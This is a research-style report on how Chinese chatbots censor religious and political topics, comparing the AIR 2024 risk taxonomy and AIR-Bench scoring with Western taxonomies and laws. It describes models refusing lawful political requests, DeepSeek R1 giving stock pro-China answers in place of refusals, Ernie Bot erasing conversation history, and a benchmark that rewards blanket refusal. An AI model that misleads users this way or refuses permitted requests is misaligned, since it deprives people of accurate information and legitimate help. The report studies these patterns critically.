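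### Trained refusals and added filters

A developer can train a model to refuse, and the model will still refuse when someone downloads it and runs it on their own computer. A company can instead add a filter to its online service that blocks certain questions or deletes answers.

DeepSeek's R1 was trained to refuse some questions. Naseh and colleagues found that this censorship persists when people run the model privately, outside DeepSeek's service. They took 96 topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and asked the model 30 questions in English about each. R1 censored every answer on 66 of the topics. The Dalai Lama was among the least censored topics, with 77% of answers censored.

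The team's larger set contained 10,030 English prompts, all of which R1 had censored. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97% of them and declined to answer only 3%, so a test that counts only refusals would miss almost all of the censorship. When the team translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. DeepSeek's V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13% of the English set.

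Filters are easier to see in the online services. Pan and Xu found that some questions made Ernie Bot suggest changing the topic, after which the earlier conversation disappeared from the user's history. Their main figures come from developer connections and don't include such deletions, so people using the ordinary apps may be blocked more often than the refusal rates indicate.

These models are cautious only about some subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on a wide range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on subjects such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

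The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested how often models repeat the Communist Party's claims. It published its results on DeepSeek in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In a later CAISI evaluation, also from NIST, answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These scores do not isolate religion or measure refusals. Khanna (2026), a US congressman, complained in August that CAISI no longer publishes such results, so newer figures may not come soon.

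### Does the pattern come from the ban?

The results are consistent with strict enforcement against cults and loose enforcement against fortune-telling, but the ban on cults may not be why chatbots refuse to discuss Falun Gong. The Party also regards the movement as a political enemy, and a model trained to avoid political trouble would refuse the same questions.

The best evidence for this explanation is an experiment without any religious prompts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models, including ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often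 when the request concerned China. They also refused requests that involved organising people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even if the planned activity supported the government.

Unlike horoscopes, Falun Gong is an organised movement in China with a record of mobilising people. A model that follows the pattern found by Liu and colleagues would treat the two very differently even if the law had never mentioned cults or superstition. This explanation overlaps with the legal one, however, since critics such as Dui Hua argue that the state chooses which groups to call cults partly by their ability to mobilise people.

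Training data could also contribute to the refusals. Decades of censorship have removed much independent writing about Falun Gong from the Chinese internet, while fortune-telling manuals are easy to find. But Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and English prompts was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, so missing Chinese text cannot account for most of the refusals. They also point out that ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The timing suggests that regulation contributes to refusals, although ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

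The evidence on fortune-telling is weaker than the evidence on cults, because none of these studies reports a refusal rate for it. It comes from people who posted about readings they got from chatbots, and those whose chatbot declined had less to share. Companies also have a commercial reason to allow fortune-telling, which is popular, and little reason under the security standards to test for superstition.

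A direct test would be to ask the same models for a *bazi* reading, an advertisement for a paid ritual to lift a curse, and neutral introductions to Falun Gong and to a banned group with little political profile, such as the Milky Way Federation. If the models described the Milky Way Federation freely but refused to discuss Falun Gong, politics would explain the refusal better than the ban on cults would. If they refused to discuss either group, the legal label itself would probably matter.

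## How do AIR 2024 and Western harm taxonomies treat the same content?

AIR 2024, a taxonomy of AI risks that researchers compiled from government and company policies, lists promoting cults and promoting feudal superstitions as separate risks and marks them as unique to China. Western taxonomies have no such entries. They cover hatred and discrimination against religious people, and they classify a dangerous group or a fake healer under extremism, fraud, manipulation or bad medical advice.

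### How researchers built AIR 2024

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, collected eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They read every line by hand, because a language model might have invented entries, extracted each risk that a document explicitly mentions, and merged different wordings of the same risk. They then grouped the 314 specific risks into 45 categories, which they grouped into 16 broader categories and then four top-level ones.

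AIR 2024 combines three activities with 20 protected traits to produce 60 entries on discrimination, and it produces 72 entries on privacy in a similar way. These two groups make up 42% of the taxonomy's 314 risks, so the risks do not correspond to 314 separate clauses.

AIR 2024 splits the Chinese prohibition, a single item in the Content Provisions, into three entries: "Undermining religious policies", "Promoting cults" and "Promoting feudal superstitions". These are among 12 entries under "Disrupting Social Order", a category labelled "China-unique". The other nine include subverting state power, damaging the state's honour and inciting unlawful demonstrations. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang et al., 2025) prints the full list.

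AIR 2024 places "Disrupting Social Order" in the broader group "Political Usage", so it classifies fortune-telling as a political risk. In 1997, China's police ministry instead listed feudal superstition with obscenity and gambling. AIR 2024 puts obscenity under sexual content and gambling under economic harm.

### Where the three entries came from

The wording cannot have come from the 2024 requirements, which do not name cults, superstition or religious policy. The taxonomy's tables match documents to the 45 broader categories, not to individual entries, so the source of the wording has to be inferred.

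Zeng, Klyman and colleagues read five Chinese government documents: the 2024 requirements, the Interim Measures, and rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and research ethics review. They did not include the Content Provisions or the State Council's measures of 2000, which contain the phrase, but they also read user agreements from DeepSeek and Baidu. They cite a 2023 DeepSeek user agreement that may be the same text as the one from its alpha test, which has all three prohibitions in one clause.

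The company agreements are therefore the most likely source. Four of the group's 12 entries support this, since they concern inciting unlawful assemblies, associations, processions and demonstrations, which Article 4 of the Interim Measures also omits. And among the companies studied, only DeepSeek and Baidu had policies that mentioned anything under "Disrupting Social Order".

If the inference is right, the phrase passed from China's older internet rules into a chatbot's terms of use, and from there into an international list of AI risks.

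### Is the category unique to China?

The label is accurate for the documents AIR 2024 compared. But its only European Union documents were the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and it covered no national laws from Europe or from Asian countries other than China. Several of those laws deal with similar content.

Vietnam's rule comes closest to China's. Its Decree 72 of 2013 on internet services, which the government replaced in 2024, forbade online propaganda for superstition in the same item as violence, obscenity, crime and "social evils". The Vietnamese term, *mê tín dị đoan*, shares its first two syllables with the Chinese *mixin* and adds a word for heterodoxy. Vietnam is also harsher on individual fortune-tellers than China, where telling a fortune is not a crime in itself. Under Article 320 of Vietnam's 2015 Penal Code, someone who tells fortunes or acts as a medium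 after already being penalized for it can go to prison for up to three years, or up to ten if a person dies as a result.

India's cable television rules of 1994 prohibit programmes that encourage "superstition or blind belief", which is about as broad as the Chinese wording. Other Indian laws are narrower. The Drugs and Magic Remedies Act of 1954 bans advertisements for talismans, mantras and charms that supposedly cure certain diseases. A 2013 law in the state of Maharashtra lists specific practices, such as preventing someone with a snake bite from getting medical treatment and using charms instead. None of these laws depends on a state policy about which religions are legitimate.

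France's law of May 2024 on "sectarian abuses" (*dérives sectaires*) punishes conduct and does not define a cult. It is an offence to bring a person into psychological or physical subjection through serious or repeated pressure, or through techniques that impair judgement, with seriously harmful results. The basic penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. It is also an offence to press a sick person to abandon treatment when stopping is clearly likely to cause them particularly serious harm. Praising a group's doctrine is not an offence under this law.

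France has also had a list of suspect groups. A parliamentary inquiry named 173 in 1995, but the list never had legal force, and in 2005 the prime minister told officials to stop relying on such lists. Chinese officials still use lists to decide which groups are cults.

British rules are the mildest of the four. Ofcom, the media regulator, allows broadcasters to show divination and the occult. They must treat demonstrations presented as real with "due objectivity" and make clear when a demonstration is entertainment. Outside religious programmes, a television psychic may not give individuals life-changing advice, such as advice about health or money. These rules apply to broadcasters, so they do not cover chatbots.

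"Promoting feudal superstitions" is therefore not unique to China in substance, although the word "feudal" is distinctive. "Promoting cults" is closer to being unique, since French law requires proof of harmful conduct, whereas China can punish the promotion of a banned group. "Undermining religious policies" also has few equivalents; the nearest is again in Vietnam, where the crime of sabotaging the state's "unity policy" includes turning religious believers against the government.

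### How Western taxonomies handle religion

Western developers and standards bodies mostly mention religion as a trait to protect. AIR 2024 combines Western and Chinese policies, so it includes these protections too. It has one entry for hate speech about religion and one for hate speech about beliefs, plus three kinds of discrimination for each trait. In total, eight entries protect believers, and three others come from the Chinese prohibition.

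Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a set of tests based on developers' usage policies, covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers similar harms. Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* describes how the company helped write 12,000 hazardous prompts for it in English and French, across 12 risk categories. These include hate, non-violent crime and specialised advice, but not cults or superstition.

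The usage policies of American AI companies work the same way. OpenAI's January 2024 policy banned tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional, and its October 2025 revision kept a similar rule. Anthropic's policy forbids hateful content about people's religion and support for violent extremists. Asking a chatbot to praise a violent sect could break such rules, but only because the sect is violent.

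The EU AI Act bans some AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerability, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This ban might cover an AI guru that pushed a lonely user into handing over their savings. The Act also bans systems that use biometric data, such as face images, to infer a person's religious beliefs. A chatbot that writes horoscopes for fun does neither, although its provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

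The two approaches give the same result for the most dangerous groups. Chinese officials class Japan's Aum Shinrikyo as a cult and Western policies class it as a terrorist organisation, so both would prohibit a request for its recruitment material. The results differ for a leaflet that sets out the beliefs of the Church of Almighty God without threatening anyone. Chinese law bans the leaflet because of whose beliefs it sets out, while a typical Western policy has no rule against it.

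### One advertisement under both systems

If a user asks a chatbot to write an advertisement for a healing ritual, the advertisement falls under China's ban on promoting feudal superstition. China's Advertising Law separately forbids superstitious content in advertisements. Under a Western policy, whether the advertisement is allowed depends on what it promises and what could happen to a customer who believed it.

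| What the advertisement offers | Chinese rules | Typical Western policy |
|---|---|---|
| A paid ritual that cures cancer | Banned as superstition, and as a false medical claim | Banned as fraud or dangerous health misinformation |
| The same ritual, with advice to stop chemotherapy | Banned on the same grounds | Banned; in France, pressing a patient to stop may also be a crime |
| A ritual that brings luck in the new year | Probably banned as superstition | Usually allowed |
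| Prayers for the sick at a registered church, with no promise of a cure | Not superstition, but subject to the rules on online religious information | Allowed |
| A meditation class run by Falun Gong, with no medical claims | Banned as promotion of a cult | Allowed |

Both systems prohibit advertising the cancer cure, and a model trained only on Western policies would probably refuse to do it. The systems differ in the rows on luck and meditation, which contain no dangerous claims. A customer who buys a lucky ritual may have wasted their money, but most Western companies treat that as the customer's choice.

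In AIR 2024, the cancer advertisement could fall under the entries on scams, pseudo-pharmaceuticals, misinformation and medical advice, as well as "Promoting feudal superstitions". The advertisement for luck fits only the entry on superstition. A test of whether models enforce the Chinese category would need prompts like the luck advertisement, because a model could refuse to advertise a cancer cure for any of the other reasons.

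### How AIR-Bench 2024 scores refusals

Zeng, Yang and colleagues turned the taxonomy into a benchmark of 5,694 prompts. For each of the 314 risks, they drafted requests with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then edited them by hand until they had five to ten good ones. They added versions in uncommon dialects and versions that appealed to an authority. This gave about 18 prompts per risk, or roughly 54 for the three religious entries.

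GPT-4o also grades the answers, with separate instructions for each risk. An answer scores 0 if it gives detailed help, even with an ethical disclaimer, 0.5 if it is ambiguous or avoids the request, and 1 if it refuses. The refusal rate is the share of answers that score 1. An answer that supplies the lucky-ritual advertisement and adds "for entertainment only" would therefore score 0, although Ofcom asks broadcasters for this kind of disclaimer.

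The automatic grades agreed well with human ones, with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the researchers ran this comparison themselves, and it shows only that GPT-4o graded much like the people in their study. A Chinese regulator might not agree. This matters most for superstition, which Chinese law does not define. GPT-4o wrote most of the grading instructions and people checked them, so an American model influenced what the study counted as promoting feudal superstition.

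The team tested 22 models from ten organisations. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet refused most often, at 89%, and DBRX Instruct, from the American company Databricks, refused least often, at 15%. These models are now old. Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024*, a release of the graded answers, covers 66 models and marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

None of the headline figures gives a refusal rate for cults or superstition. Zeng, Yang and colleagues present the results for individual risks as heat maps, and Stanford NLP (2024) posted a file of those scores in July 2024. The overall score is a poor substitute because the three entries on cults, superstition and religious policy make up only about 1% of the taxonomy. A model could answer every prompt about them and still refuse about 99% of the benchmark.

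### Is refusal safe, or is it censorship?

In the AIR 2024 paper, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues warn that covering more risks "is not necessarily a good thing". They call it censorship when Chinese regulators force companies to avoid some of the risks in their policies. Their examples are subverting state power, damaging state interests and undermining national unity, which the taxonomy puts in the same group as cults and superstition.

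All nine of them also worked on the benchmark, which gives a model a higher score for refusing those requests. In the benchmark paper, Zeng, Yang and colleagues compare three earlier safety tests with the taxonomy and find that none covers "Disrupting Social Order", which they count among the "critical categories" those tests miss. They describe a higher refusal rate as better alignment with safety guidelines, but add that refusing everything "may not be ideal", because safety requirements vary by place and use and models can be too cautious.

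The benchmark is defensible because its purpose is to compare models with the rules that governments and companies have, and a company that wants to operate in China needs to know whether its model breaks Chinese rules. Scores are available by category, so anyone who objects to this category can leave it out. The effect on the total is also small, since all 12 entries account for about 4% of the score if the prompts are spread evenly.

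But a single average doesn't show this choice. The UK government's library of AI tests includes the benchmark, and Inspect Evals' *AIR Bench* shows how to run it with one command. A developer in London who runs it may not know that a model scores better if it refuses to criticise China's religious policy. Calling the result a "safety refusal rate" also suggests that each refusal prevented some harm.

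The censorship objection is strongest for the entry "Undermining religious policies", because criticizing government policy is ordinary political speech and the entry requires no harm to anyone. For "Promoting cults", its strength depends on the group, since the Chinese label covers both violent and peaceful ones. It is weakest for superstition used to sell false cures, but other entries in the taxonomy already cover those cures. The researchers' examples of censorship include none of the three entries, so it is unclear which of these restrictions they would consider censorship.

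AIR-Bench 2024 also lacks a check on excessive caution, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* describes a 450-prompt test that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones, so a model loses marks for refusing too much. China's security standards similarly let a model refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, so a chatbot that refused everything would fail the Chinese assessment.
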